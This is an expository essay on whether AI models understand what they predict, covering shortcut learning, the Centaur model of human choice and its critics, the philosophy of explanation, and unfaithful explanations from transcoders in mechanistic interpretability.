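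The second version, with phenylalanine, is the stronger evidence. A pocket lined with glycine is still a cavity of about the right size, so it is a reasonable guess for a program that has to put the ligand somewhere. With phenylalanine, the ligand and the protein would have to occupy the same space, which any model of the forces between atoms would penalize heavily. The programs had probably learned a shortcut, like predicting a ball's fall from its weight, that proteins with this overall sequence hold ATP at this spot, as the natural proteins they trained on do.

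The training data made the shortcut easy to learn. Experimental structures of a protein with a ligand nearly always show the two bound together, so the programs had few examples of a ligand failing to bind. The failure may hardly matter to a chemist who wants to place a known type of drug in a natural protein, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a mutation in the binding site will make a tumour resistant to that drug.

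### Defined correctly, applied wrongly

Examiners infer a person's understanding from a few answers. A teacher testing whether a pupil understands the ABAB rhyme scheme might ask for a definition and one example. If the pupil explains that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, the teacher assumes that the pupil can also recognise such a verse. This usually works because people tend to misunderstand in a limited number of ways, and a few well-chosen questions rule those out.

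*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these *keystone questions* and argues that they do not work for language models. A model may answer them correctly and then misapply the concept in ways that no person who gave those answers would. The paper describes this failure as pervasive in the models of the time and concludes that benchmarks designed for people may not measure the same thing in models.

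That conclusion about benchmarks is well founded, and it does not depend on any theory of understanding. On the ability account, defining a concept and applying it are separate abilities, and a test of one is good evidence of the other only in systems where they go together. The failure's implications for the model's internal representations are less clear. The model may have memorised the definition as text that has no connection to the mechanism that writes verse, as one would expect if its understanding is fractured. But rhyme depends on sound, and a language model works with pieces of written words. It could represent the ABAB pattern perfectly and still fail because it cannot reliably identify which words rhyme.

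### Easy questions, asked again

Language models have improved a great deal since then, and their remaining failures on simple tasks are mostly failures of consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the test also checks whether a model that can do a task can still do it when the task changes slightly.

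On single tries, the five best of 18 models scored between 96 and 98 percent, and each got at least one right answer in every family. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8 percent, and the best reached 92.4 percent.

A drop of about that size would follow from occasional random slips. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will give four right answers in a row with probability

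0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885.

So the lower figure is not by itself evidence of a second, hidden problem. But it is still the figure that matters to anyone who wants to leave a model to do a routine job unsupervised, which is largely what Kelly and colleagues argue.

The choice of questions also affects what the scores mean. Each original question had to be one that at least one of five models current in May and June 2026 got wrong at least once in four tries. A failure on it also had to look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but it presumably makes the error rates higher than they would be on easy questions in general.

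Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. A model that misses a wisp of steam may have the right procedure for counting mugs but, like the taxi network, apply it to the wrong situation.

People make mistakes too. Those without special training averaged 83.7 percent on SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions that includes some trick questions. Only nine people took part, and the site has since crossed out its statement that they outperformed every model. Experts are also inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews more than a century of research on marking, in which teachers gave identical examination papers marks that differed by dozens of points and disagreed with their own earlier marks. In one experiment, 28 graders of computing work showed close to zero agreement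 even though they shared a marking guide.

Nobody concludes from this that the teachers don't understand their subjects. We attribute a person's slip to fatigue or inattention because we have other evidence of what they know, and because they often recognize the mistake when someone points it out. Researchers have to gather that other evidence for a network, as Beckmann and colleagues did.

A system can also be consistent without much understanding, as a lookup table is. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that when a question about values is reworded, people give the same answer about 85 percent of the time, while eight of nine models did so every time. This is little evidence that the models understand those values better than people do.

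### When more training removes the failure

A system can also fail because its model is correct but too narrow. The falling-distance equation describes gravity correctly but is wrong for a skydiver. The random-walk taxi network has a different limit. It was trained only on rides of fewer than 100 moves, so it has no trained way to track how far along a longer ride it is, even if its map is accurate. Such failures show where a model stops applying, and Chen and colleagues recommend adjusting the claim of understanding to fit, by narrowing either the system or the target it supposedly understands.

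Developers usually respond to such a failure by adding data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a global model trained on a database of cyclones as well as on general weather. Earlier global models predicted storms' paths well but their strength poorly. This one predicts strength better than specialised regional models do, and its path forecasts are as good as those the best global models make more than a day later.

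The improvement is real, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center already use the model. But the improvement does not answer the question that Sun and colleagues asked, because the training data now include strong storms, which are therefore no longer out of distribution. The network may have learned how storms intensify, or it may have learned what many particular storms looked like before they intensified. Forecast scores on similar storms cannot show which it learned. Meteorologists did learn from the result that large-scale weather data must contain more information about a storm's strength than they had thought, since the model's input is coarser than that of conventional models.

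In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the random walks from the original taxi study, but went through the data six times instead of once. With a 75 percent chance of a random detour at each step, an ordinary transformer produced valid routes 85 percent of the time, up from 74 percent. A version trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn reached 95 percent, and the false streets in its implied map were few and mostly short-range. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a related training change also helped networks trained on shortest routes cope better with detours.

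Beckmann and colleagues tested whether networks that navigate better also have better maps. They compared three networks trained on random walks, using their severe detour test and a probe for whether each network represents which intersection a given move leads to.

| Network | Moves whose result the probe recovered | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|
| Large, ordinary training | 89.2% | 63.1% |
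| Small, ordinary training | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Small, also predicts its next state | 94.8% | 78.5% |

The small ordinary network completed many more detours than the large one, although the probe recovered fewer streets from the small network. Among the small networks, the new training objective made the streets much easier to recover but barely changed the success rate. The large network loses track of its position about three times as often as the small ordinary one, and Beckmann and colleagues attribute its poorer navigation to this. Ranking the three networks' maps by detour scores alone would give the wrong order.

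## Models that predict human behaviour and brain activity

Researchers could check the taxi networks against a street map, but nobody has such a map of the human mind. People who model behaviour and brain activity can therefore test their models on little besides their predictions. They disagree about what else, besides outputs, a model must share with people to explain what people do.

### Chomsky and Norvig

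At a 2011 MIT symposium, the linguist Noam Chomsky complained that builders of statistical language models had a notion of success that was new in the history of science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". The computer scientist Peter Norvig quotes the remark and replies to it in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*.

Physics provides the best argument for Chomsky's side. Someone could film leaves blowing past a window for years and train a model to predict the next few seconds quite well, but physicists roll balls down smooth slopes because a smooth slope isolates one cause. Chomsky drew a similar contrast between physics and gathering data in a 2010 lecture, part of which appears in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*. What people say depends on their grammar, but also on lapses of memory, interruptions and changes of mind. Chomsky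 calls the knowledge of grammar *competence* and the actual speech *performance*. A model fitted to performance fits the combined effect of all these causes, and its accuracy doesn't show what each one contributed.

Norvig answers that a simple principle can feel like insight and still be wrong. In a trillion words of English text, the spelling rule "I before E" is right 79 percent of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers that to 75 percent, because of words like "science" and "society". Norvig thinks that much of grammar is similarly untidy and that a theory of language has to fit what people actually say.

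Norvig also disputes one of Chomsky's most famous examples. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although no English speaker had come across either. Norvig trained a crude statistical model on books published from 1800 to 1954, and it gave the grammatical version about 10,000 times the probability of the reversed one. He accepts a different objection, that a model that uses only a fixed number of preceding words can't match "she" with "fiddles" if enough repetitions of "ever" come between them. But this objection applies only to models with that limit, and later models can keep track of the subject.

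The two sides are closest on a small example of Norvig's. When *n* Supreme Court justices meet and each shakes hands with every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 handshakes. A table listing the totals for zero to nine justices gives the same numbers, so Norvig considers it the same theory. He thinks people prefer the formula for other reasons, such as that it would still be useful if Congress added a justice. Norvig seems to concede more here than he intends. The formula gives 45 handshakes for ten justices because it describes how handshakes come about, and Woodward expects an explanation to answer questions like what would happen with one more justice.

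### Ten million choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a statistical model of human behaviour. The researchers made it by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on records of 160 psychology experiments, covering 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each participant's session in English, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. They trained the model to predict only the choices.

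To test it, they held back a tenth of the participants and scored each prediction by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.693. Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a collection of existing cognitive models 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the cognitive models. It outperformed the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

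Binz and colleagues also tried tasks that were not in the training data.

| New task | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar game with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options, where the closest training task had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions based on a law school test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

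The first two results are impressive, but the third is harder to judge. Questions on that law school test normally offer five answers, and giving each one equal probability would score 1.61, so beating Llama there doesn't necessarily mean predicting people well.

Predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones is easier than producing a whole session. Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur generate whole sessions in three tasks, basing each choice on its own earlier ones. In one, the *horizon task*, participants choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, and have either one free choice or six. With six, it helps to explore first. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people 52.8, and Binz and colleagues report that it explored to a similar degree.

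### What happens when researchers change the task

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks that people cannot do. According to Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), it recalled 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven, and gave reaction times of one millisecond. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that a model without basic human limits cannot tell psychologists much about how the mind works. The objection is fair if Centaur is meant to explain memory, because those limits cause many of the errors that memory researchers study, but it matters less if the goal is only to predict choices in ordinary experiments.

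Other critics suspect that Centaur predicts choices mostly from patterns in earlier choices. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, report that Centaur beat the cognitive models even without a description of the task, but that in other tasks it did worse than those models once the history of choices was removed. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further with the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always output the letter J, or deleted everything except the sequence of choices.

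Without instructions, or when told to output J, Centaur still did better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. Given only the choices, it did better on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions. But it predicted best when the original text was intact, so it was making some use of that text.

Centaur's failure to output J when ordered to is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the record below the order showed a participant who often pressed other keys. A psychologist reading the same page would also expect that person to keep ignoring the order. The test with only the choices is more informative because it shows how much of Centaur's lead could come from the sequence of choices alone.

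Part of that lead may also come from how Binz and colleagues set up the comparison. They gave each cognitive model one group of settings for all participants, while Centaur could adjust to each person using their earlier choices. Suppose half the participants repeat their last choice 80 percent of the time, and the other half switch 80 percent of the time. A model with one setting for everybody can do no better than 50 percent, a score of 0.693. A model that adjusts to each person's earlier choices soon distinguishes the two groups and scores 0.500. That gap is wider than Centaur's average lead of 0.13, even though the second model has no better theory of how either group decides. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately.

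Their main criticism concerns sessions that Centaur generates by itself. In one task, the first of two options pays off 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, and after 50 trials the odds swap. If a participant switches to the second option on trial 56 and stays with it through trial 100, a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. But when that model runs on its own choices, it never switches.

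Centaur did better, but it often adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end. The original Llama predicted the choices less well than Centaur but adapted better. However, the comparison data for this task came from a simple learning model, not from people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, people have to work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people did, and a model designed for the task both predicted and generated behaviour better than Centaur.

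Namazova and colleagues also ran the horizon task and found that Centaur's choices did not depend on the number of free choices in the way people's do. This partly conflicts with what Binz and colleagues reported. Centaur could match people's average rewards without exploring when they would, but the two accounts of its exploration are hard to reconcile. Resolving the conflict would require running both analyses on the same simulated sessions.

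The Centaur researchers had not responded to Live Science when it published their critics' findings in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Their paper's tests on new tasks already address some of the criticism, but Liu and Ding did not examine those tests. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the programme but enough to "shift the burden of proof".

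Newer work tries to fit the model to individual people. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes plans to add facts about each participant, such as age or obsessive-compulsive traits, to the training data. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) predicts a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. In one family of tasks, its error was 0.790 with the real records of behaviour and 0.858 with shuffled ones, so the model had learned something about individuals that carries over between tasks. The original Centaur's error was 1.580.

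### Matching the parts of the mechanism

Even if Centaur predicted human behaviour perfectly, it might not explain that behaviour. *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), by the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver, sets out a widely used condition for explanation. A model explains a phenomenon if its variables correspond to parts, activities or features of the mechanism that produces it, and if the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. The model may omit or simplify details, but some of it has to map onto the mechanism.

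One of their examples is a model of finger movements. If you wag both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and speed up, at some point they will switch to moving as mirror images. Let *φ* be the difference in timing between the fingers, with 0° for mirror-image motion and 180° for parallel motion. In the model, *φ* changes at the rate

−*a* sin *φ* − 2*b* sin 2*φ*.

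Close to 180°, a small deviation *ε* grows at the rate (*a* − 4*b*)*ε*. Parallel motion is therefore stable only while *b* is more than a quarter of *a*, and the model assumes that the ratio of *b* to *a* falls as the fingers speed up. The model predicts the switch very well. But *a* and *b* don't stand for any known property of nerves or muscles, so Kaplan and Craver say the model describes the switch without explaining it, which in this report's terms means that it saves the appearance.

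Networks that recognise objects in photographs seem to be better candidates, because they are built somewhat like the brain, with layers that process an image in stages as the brain's visual areas do. To compare the two, researchers show the same pictures to a network and to a person or a monkey, and record the activity in both. They then train a probe to predict the brain recordings from the network's activity.

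Binz and colleagues used the same method on brain scans of 94 people playing one of their decision games. Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, but accurate prediction does not show that the network computes or uses the information as the brain does.

Bowers and colleagues make a related objection in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023). In ordinary photographs, many properties occur together. Suppose a brain area responds only to an object's shape and a network registers only its texture. If shape and texture are correlated at 0.9 across the photographs, the network will account for 81 percent of the variation in the brain area's activity (0.9² = 0.81) without representing shape. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two properties by giving a picture of a cat the skin of an elephant. People see a cat, but networks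 trained on photographs tended to label it an elephant.

Bowers and colleagues conclude that such networks account for almost none of the findings in the psychology of vision. In their response to commentators, they list some basic facts that a model should account for. People see fine detail in colour only across about two degrees, roughly a thumbnail at arm's length, and move their eyes about three times a second, yet they have the impression of a detailed scene. They also identify objects in about 150 milliseconds. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition* (Error Statistics, 2026) relates this criticism to the idea of a *severe test*, one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. Rearranging the parts of an object is a severe test of the claim that networks recognise objects as people do, but predicting brain activity for more photographs is not, because a network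 that relied on texture would also pass.

Defenders of the networks replied that Bowers and colleagues offered no better model, and that studying one effect at a time would leave the field with many small theories that don't fit together. They would rather add the psychological experiments to public benchmarks, so that one model has to pass them all. Others agreed that prediction is not enough but thought it a necessary first step. Bowers and colleagues object to treating a prediction score as evidence that the network works like the brain, but they do not reject neural networks as models of vision.

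It is more reasonable to apply Kaplan and Craver's condition to larger parts, such as a layer of the model and a brain area, than to require a match between individual neurons. No two monkeys have visual areas that correspond neuron by neuron, so if the condition required one-to-one matching, one monkey's brain could not be a model of another's. Researchers can compare the larger parts by testing whether damage or stimulation has similar effects in both. Such a test intervenes on each system, and passing it would be much better evidence than a high prediction score.

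### Prediction or understanding first

In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that the models that predict the brain best tend to give scientists the least understanding. One of Chirimuuta's two cases is the motor cortex, which helps to control movement. In an older model, each neuron has a preferred direction of arm movement, and its firing rate varies with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the arm's actual direction. A neuron might fire 35 times a second in its preferred direction, 20 times at right angles to it and 5 times in the opposite direction. Adding up all the neurons' preferred directions, each weighted according to the neuron's firing, gives a fair estimate of where the arm is going.

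Neural networks trained on the same kind of recordings predict movements more accurately, which helps engineers trying to give paralysed people control of a cursor or a robot arm. But a scientist can work out what will happen if the arm turns a little from the older model, and not from a trained network. The older model is therefore more useful for understanding, even though it is less accurate because real neurons don't follow its cosine rule exactly. Chirimuuta takes this as support for a non-factive account of understanding, like Elgin's.

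In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017), Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall recommend that psychology put prediction ahead of explanation. They argue that the field has spent decades on elaborate causal theories that hardly predict behaviour. One reason is that researchers often judge a theory by its fit to the data they built it on. If a researcher fits 50 people's scores using 20 columns of random numbers, the columns will account for about 41 percent of the variation on average (20/49), but for none of it in new people. Yarkoni and Westfall want psychologists to use larger samples, penalise complicated models and always test theories on people whose data weren't used to build them. They expect better explanations to follow in time.

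This is a strong argument against theories that cannot predict, but a weaker one for treating good predictors as explanations, because models that predict equally well can imply different causes, as the example of treatment and recovery showed. It does not really conflict with Chirimuuta's argument, which concerns what scientists lose once their predictions are good.

Binz and colleagues analysed an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of different reliability. From records of the choices, the language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings but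 a good rating from a more reliable expert.

Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two scores. One counts every good rating as 1. The other counts a good rating as 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125, going from the best of the four experts to the worst. A product that only the best expert likes scores 1 on both, while one that only the two worst experts like scores 2 and 0.375. The first product has the higher average if the second score gets more than about 62 percent of the weight. On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the strict rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the new formula 71.7.

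So prediction and understanding do not always trade off, at least for a task this small. Eight yes-or-no ratings allow only 256 problems, and recordings from the motor cortex are far more complicated. Centaur was useful despite being opaque, because the researchers used it to find where their theory failed, and the resulting formula can be used without it. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) automates more of the process. AI agents designed fifty experiments, ran each on 25 participants simulated by Centaur and built theories from the results. Tests on ten experiments with real people showed that theories from simulated data can carry over to humans.

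### Two answers to the charge of opacity

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that understanding is limited mainly by *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to its target, rather than by the model's opacity. Doctors already know that the look of a mole is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles from photographs can add to what they understand. An equally opaque network said to detect sexual orientation from faces has no comparable evidence behind it, and making its workings transparent would not provide any.

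Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, thinks that good evidence for the link is not enough for understanding. Beisbart considers a scientist who trains a network and gets a correct prediction but knows little about how the network made it. Drawing on several theories of understanding, Beisbart holds that the scientist understands why the predicted thing happens only if they have a largely correct explanation, accept it with good reason, and can reason with it.

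The scientist usually fails at the start. They can say only that the inputs were such and such, that outputs depend on inputs in the way the network computes, and that the prediction follows. Nothing in this argument is recognisably a law, a cause or a mechanism. A conventional weather simulation can be just as hard to follow, but its programmers put the equations of fluid motion into it, so people know that it contains an explanation. A network might contain one too, but a scientist who trusts that it does still doesn't know what the explanation is, just as someone can be sure that Berta knows where the party is without knowing where to go.

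Researchers sometimes find out what a network contains. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained one on the orbits of the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the designers had already built in forces between pairs of bodies and two of Newton's laws of motion. Scientists can also learn about causes by running a model many times. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger ran a climate model learned from data with and without human influence on the atmosphere, and the model reproduced the observed warming only when they included that influence. But scientists can identify a cause this way only if the input they change is not a proxy for some other cause that the model leaves out.

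Beisbart objects to Sullivan that strong evidence may link a network only to correlations in its target. One of Sullivan's examples, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from health records. However well researchers confirm its predictions, a doctor does not learn from them why a particular patient is ill. That seems right, but Sullivan could accept it, because learning which features go with a disease is a kind of understanding even if it does not explain a particular case. For Centaur, the critics' tests have mostly raised Sullivan's worry. Even if Centaur passed them all, Beisbart's worry would remain until somebody extracted an explanation, as Binz and colleagues did for the product ratings.

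### What is possible in a language

Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, defend a middle position on the models that Chomsky objected to. They argue that a model can capture the *modal structure* of its target, meaning what is possible, impossible or likely there, without representing the causes. Kepler's model of the solar system contains no forces, but it correctly implies that Venus must show a full set of phases, like the Moon, because its orbit lies inside the Earth's. Similarly, people made precise and reliable thermometers decades before they had a good theory of what temperature is.

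A grammar also determines what is possible. English requires "the keys to the cabinet are", even though the noun nearest the verb is singular. In a study cited by Ladyman and Nefdt, Tal Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. It was right 99 percent of the time overall and 82 percent with as many as four misleading nouns between the subject and the verb. In another study, networks gave a low probability to words in positions that the grammar requires to be empty, such as the one after "met" in "Who did Linda say Vinesh met?"

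Some linguists object that language models could learn *impossible languages*, whose rules no human language follows, as easily as human ones. If so, the models could not help explain why human languages are the way they are. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training a small version of GPT-2 on altered forms of English, and it had more trouble with the unnatural ones. This answers the claim that the models learn both equally easily. But having difficulty learning a language is different from being unable to learn it, so the result only partly supports the idea that the models capture the limits of human language.

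Ladyman and Nefdt place language models "somewhere between Ptolemy's and Kepler's models of the solar system", and don't claim that the models work as speakers do. Chomsky could accept all this and reply that linguistics is about the speaker's mind, so capturing what a language permits leaves out what matters. Many linguists define their subject more broadly, and for them a model of the language itself is worth having.

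Prediction also shows the difference between modelling a language and modelling its speakers. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that language models now predict the next word much better than people can. The models are trained on far more text than any person reads, and they can recall exact words from many pages back. This makes them worse at modelling readers, who slow down at words they did not expect. A model of readers may need a poorer memory, even if that makes it worse at predicting the next word.

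## Explanations of a network that match its behaviour but not its workings

Researchers mostly don't know how language models predict text so well. Those working in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find out by studying a network's internal calculations, but their explanations, like Ptolemy's account of Mars, can match the behaviour without correctly describing what produces it.

Researchers can read every weight in a network, record every unit, repeat a run exactly and change any value during it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this access has not made networks easy to understand. Researchers know every multiplication a network performs, but not which ones belong together or what they achieve.

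### Same outputs, different steps

An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if its outputs match the network's. It has *mechanistic faithfulness* if its steps match the steps the network takes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw this distinction, though they call the second kind "explanatory" faithfulness.

Two programs can sort the same list by different steps. To sort 3, 2, 1, one finds the smallest number and swaps it with the first, which gives 1, 2, 3. The other puts the first two numbers in order, which gives 2, 3, 1, and then moves the 1 to the front. Both sort every list correctly, so their outputs would not reveal which one a computer is running, however unusual the list. Mechanistic faithfulness therefore requires more than agreement out of distribution.

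Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that the values it gives for each layer match the network's activity in that layer. They argue that a network that does well on new inputs has picked up regularities in its training data, and that its internal steps amount to an implicit explanation of its outputs, which researchers can try to extract. They accept that some networks memorise answers or use a bag of heuristics, and a faithful explanation of such a network would have to be equally untidy.

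A network clearly takes a definite series of steps, since anyone can print them out, but it is much less clear whether those steps have only one correct description in terms people can follow. A layer contains only numbers, while an explanation uses terms like "the digit to carry", so somebody has to specify how the numbers correspond to those terms before comparing the two.

### A stand-in for a layer

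The units of a language model are hard to interpret because each one typically responds to several unrelated things (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). One way around this is to replace a layer with a *transcoder*, a simpler part that is easier to interpret. Researchers record the layer's inputs and outputs, then train the transcoder to produce the same output from the same input. They usually give it far more units than the layer has but penalise it for using many at once, so that only a few are active on any input. Ideally, each unit then responds to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas.

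Researchers can then trace how the transcoder's units affect one another and treat the result as an explanation of the network. But they train the transcoder only to match the layer's output while keeping few units active, so it may compute that output by a different method from the layer's.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, shows what can go wrong in a very small network. In the example from Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, the network receives a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. It uses two units per number:

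|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*),

where ReLU(*x*) is *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs are lists in which some numbers are random, between −1 and 1, and the rest are 0. A transcoder trained on such lists found the network's own method, with the same two units per number.

Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear about 5 percent of the time. The transcoder developed a unit that detected this whole list and produced the whole answer. The network has no such unit and processes this list like any other. The transcoder's training penalised active units, which favoured memorisation because the network's method needs three active units for this list and memorisation needs only one. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of how often the list appeared and how heavily training penalised active units.

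A version with round numbers, limited to the first three places and without negative numbers, shows how good such a stand-in can look. The memorising unit computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and adds the result to all three outputs. The unit for the first place computes ReLU(*x*₁ − 0.6*x*₂ − 0.6*x*₃), so it stays off when all three numbers are 1. The units for the other two places work the same way.

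| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

This transcoder will seldom be wrong if nearly all the lists, apart from the repeated one, have at most one nonzero number. A researcher who checked it on ordinary inputs would conclude that the network had memorised 1, 1, 1.

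In the last row, lowering the first input a little should affect only the first output, but in the transcoder it lowers all three. To correct this, Olah added a penalty for differences in how each output responds to a small change in each input (the table of these responses is called the Jacobian). The memorising unit disappeared, although some other units still differed slightly from the network's. Olah doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real network, where units that serve several purposes blur the responses.

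Olah describes the work as very preliminary. It proves that a transcoder can use a different method from the network's, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in language models. An ordinary transcoder's method can also differ only so much from the network's, because the transcoder has to reproduce the network's activity after every layer. Similarly, a sorting program that had to match another program's list after each step could hardly use a different method.

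### Two steps rewritten as one

A *cross-layer transcoder* relaxes that limit. Each of its units reads the network's activity at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. When several layers in a row strengthen the same signal, one unit can represent them all. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million units to study one of Anthropic's models.

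*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows that the same freedom can hide steps. It uses a hand-built network that computes

(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*),

where XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network's first layer works out the two XORs, and a single unit in the second layer checks that both are true.

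The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output of both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer units ever activated. Its first-layer units recognised combinations of all four inputs, including the four combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. The network itself works out the XORs first, and disabling its second-layer unit destroys the answer. The transcoder's explanation would therefore mislead readers into thinking that the network looks the answer up.

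The penalty is again the cause, because switching on another unit in the second layer increases it, while having an already active unit also write to that layer increases it very little. In one common version, the penalty on a unit grows with the square root of the number of layers it writes to, so writing equally strongly to four layers adds only twice the penalty of writing to one.

The table is small here because there are only four inputs. With ten XORs instead of two, the two-step method would need 21 units, while a table would need an entry for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 input combinations that make the expression true. A transcoder is therefore unlikely to replace a large calculation entirely with a table, though it may still skip some steps.

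The evidence from real language models is only suggestive. The researchers compared two kinds of transcoder on Gemma 2, a small Google model, as it completed a standard software licence with the word "sell". With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the model appeared to be using its general ability to continue a list of verbs, plus some memory of this licence. With the cross-layer transcoder, it appeared to have simply memorised the text. Nobody knows which steps the model actually took, so the cross-layer explanation could be right in this case.

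### Two ways to build XOR

Transcoders are one method among several, so a stricter test might single out the right explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility using networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations.

XOR can be built from simpler operations in more than one way. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true:

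(*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*).

Another is to check for each input on its own:

(*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*).

Both explanations give the right answer for all four inputs, so behaviour cannot distinguish them. Looking inside a network does not always settle the matter either, since the following network fits both. Its first layer has three units, which compute *a* OR *b*, *a* AND *b*, and a copy of *a*. Its second layer has two units. Both turn on only when the OR unit is on and the AND unit is off, but one also requires the copy of *a* to be on and the other requires it to be off. The output is on if either second-layer unit is on.

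| *a*, *b* | OR | AND | Copy of *a* | *a* without *b* | *b* without *a* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strictest common test is an intervention that swaps part of the network's activity between two inputs. If the network runs on 1, 0 but the AND unit is given its value from 1, 1, the OR-and-AND explanation predicts an output of 0, because OR and AND are both on. The network does output 0, because AND switches off both second-layer units. If the network runs on 0, 0 but the "*a* without *b*" unit is given its value from 1, 0, the other explanation predicts an output of 1, and the output is 1. Every other swap also gives the output that the matching explanation predicts, so both explanations get a perfect score.

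The conflict in this example is not very deep, because the OR-and-AND explanation is right about the first layer and the other is right about the second. A full description would include both. Neither explanation would be fully faithful by itself under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which involves comparing every layer.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two layers of three units to compute XOR and looked for explanations in two ways. They first searched for *circuits*, subsets of the units and connections that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits, which had on average about 536 consistent interpretations each as logical operations. They then searched for places in the network where either of two methods of computing XOR would pass the swap test perfectly. They found 159, including some for each method.

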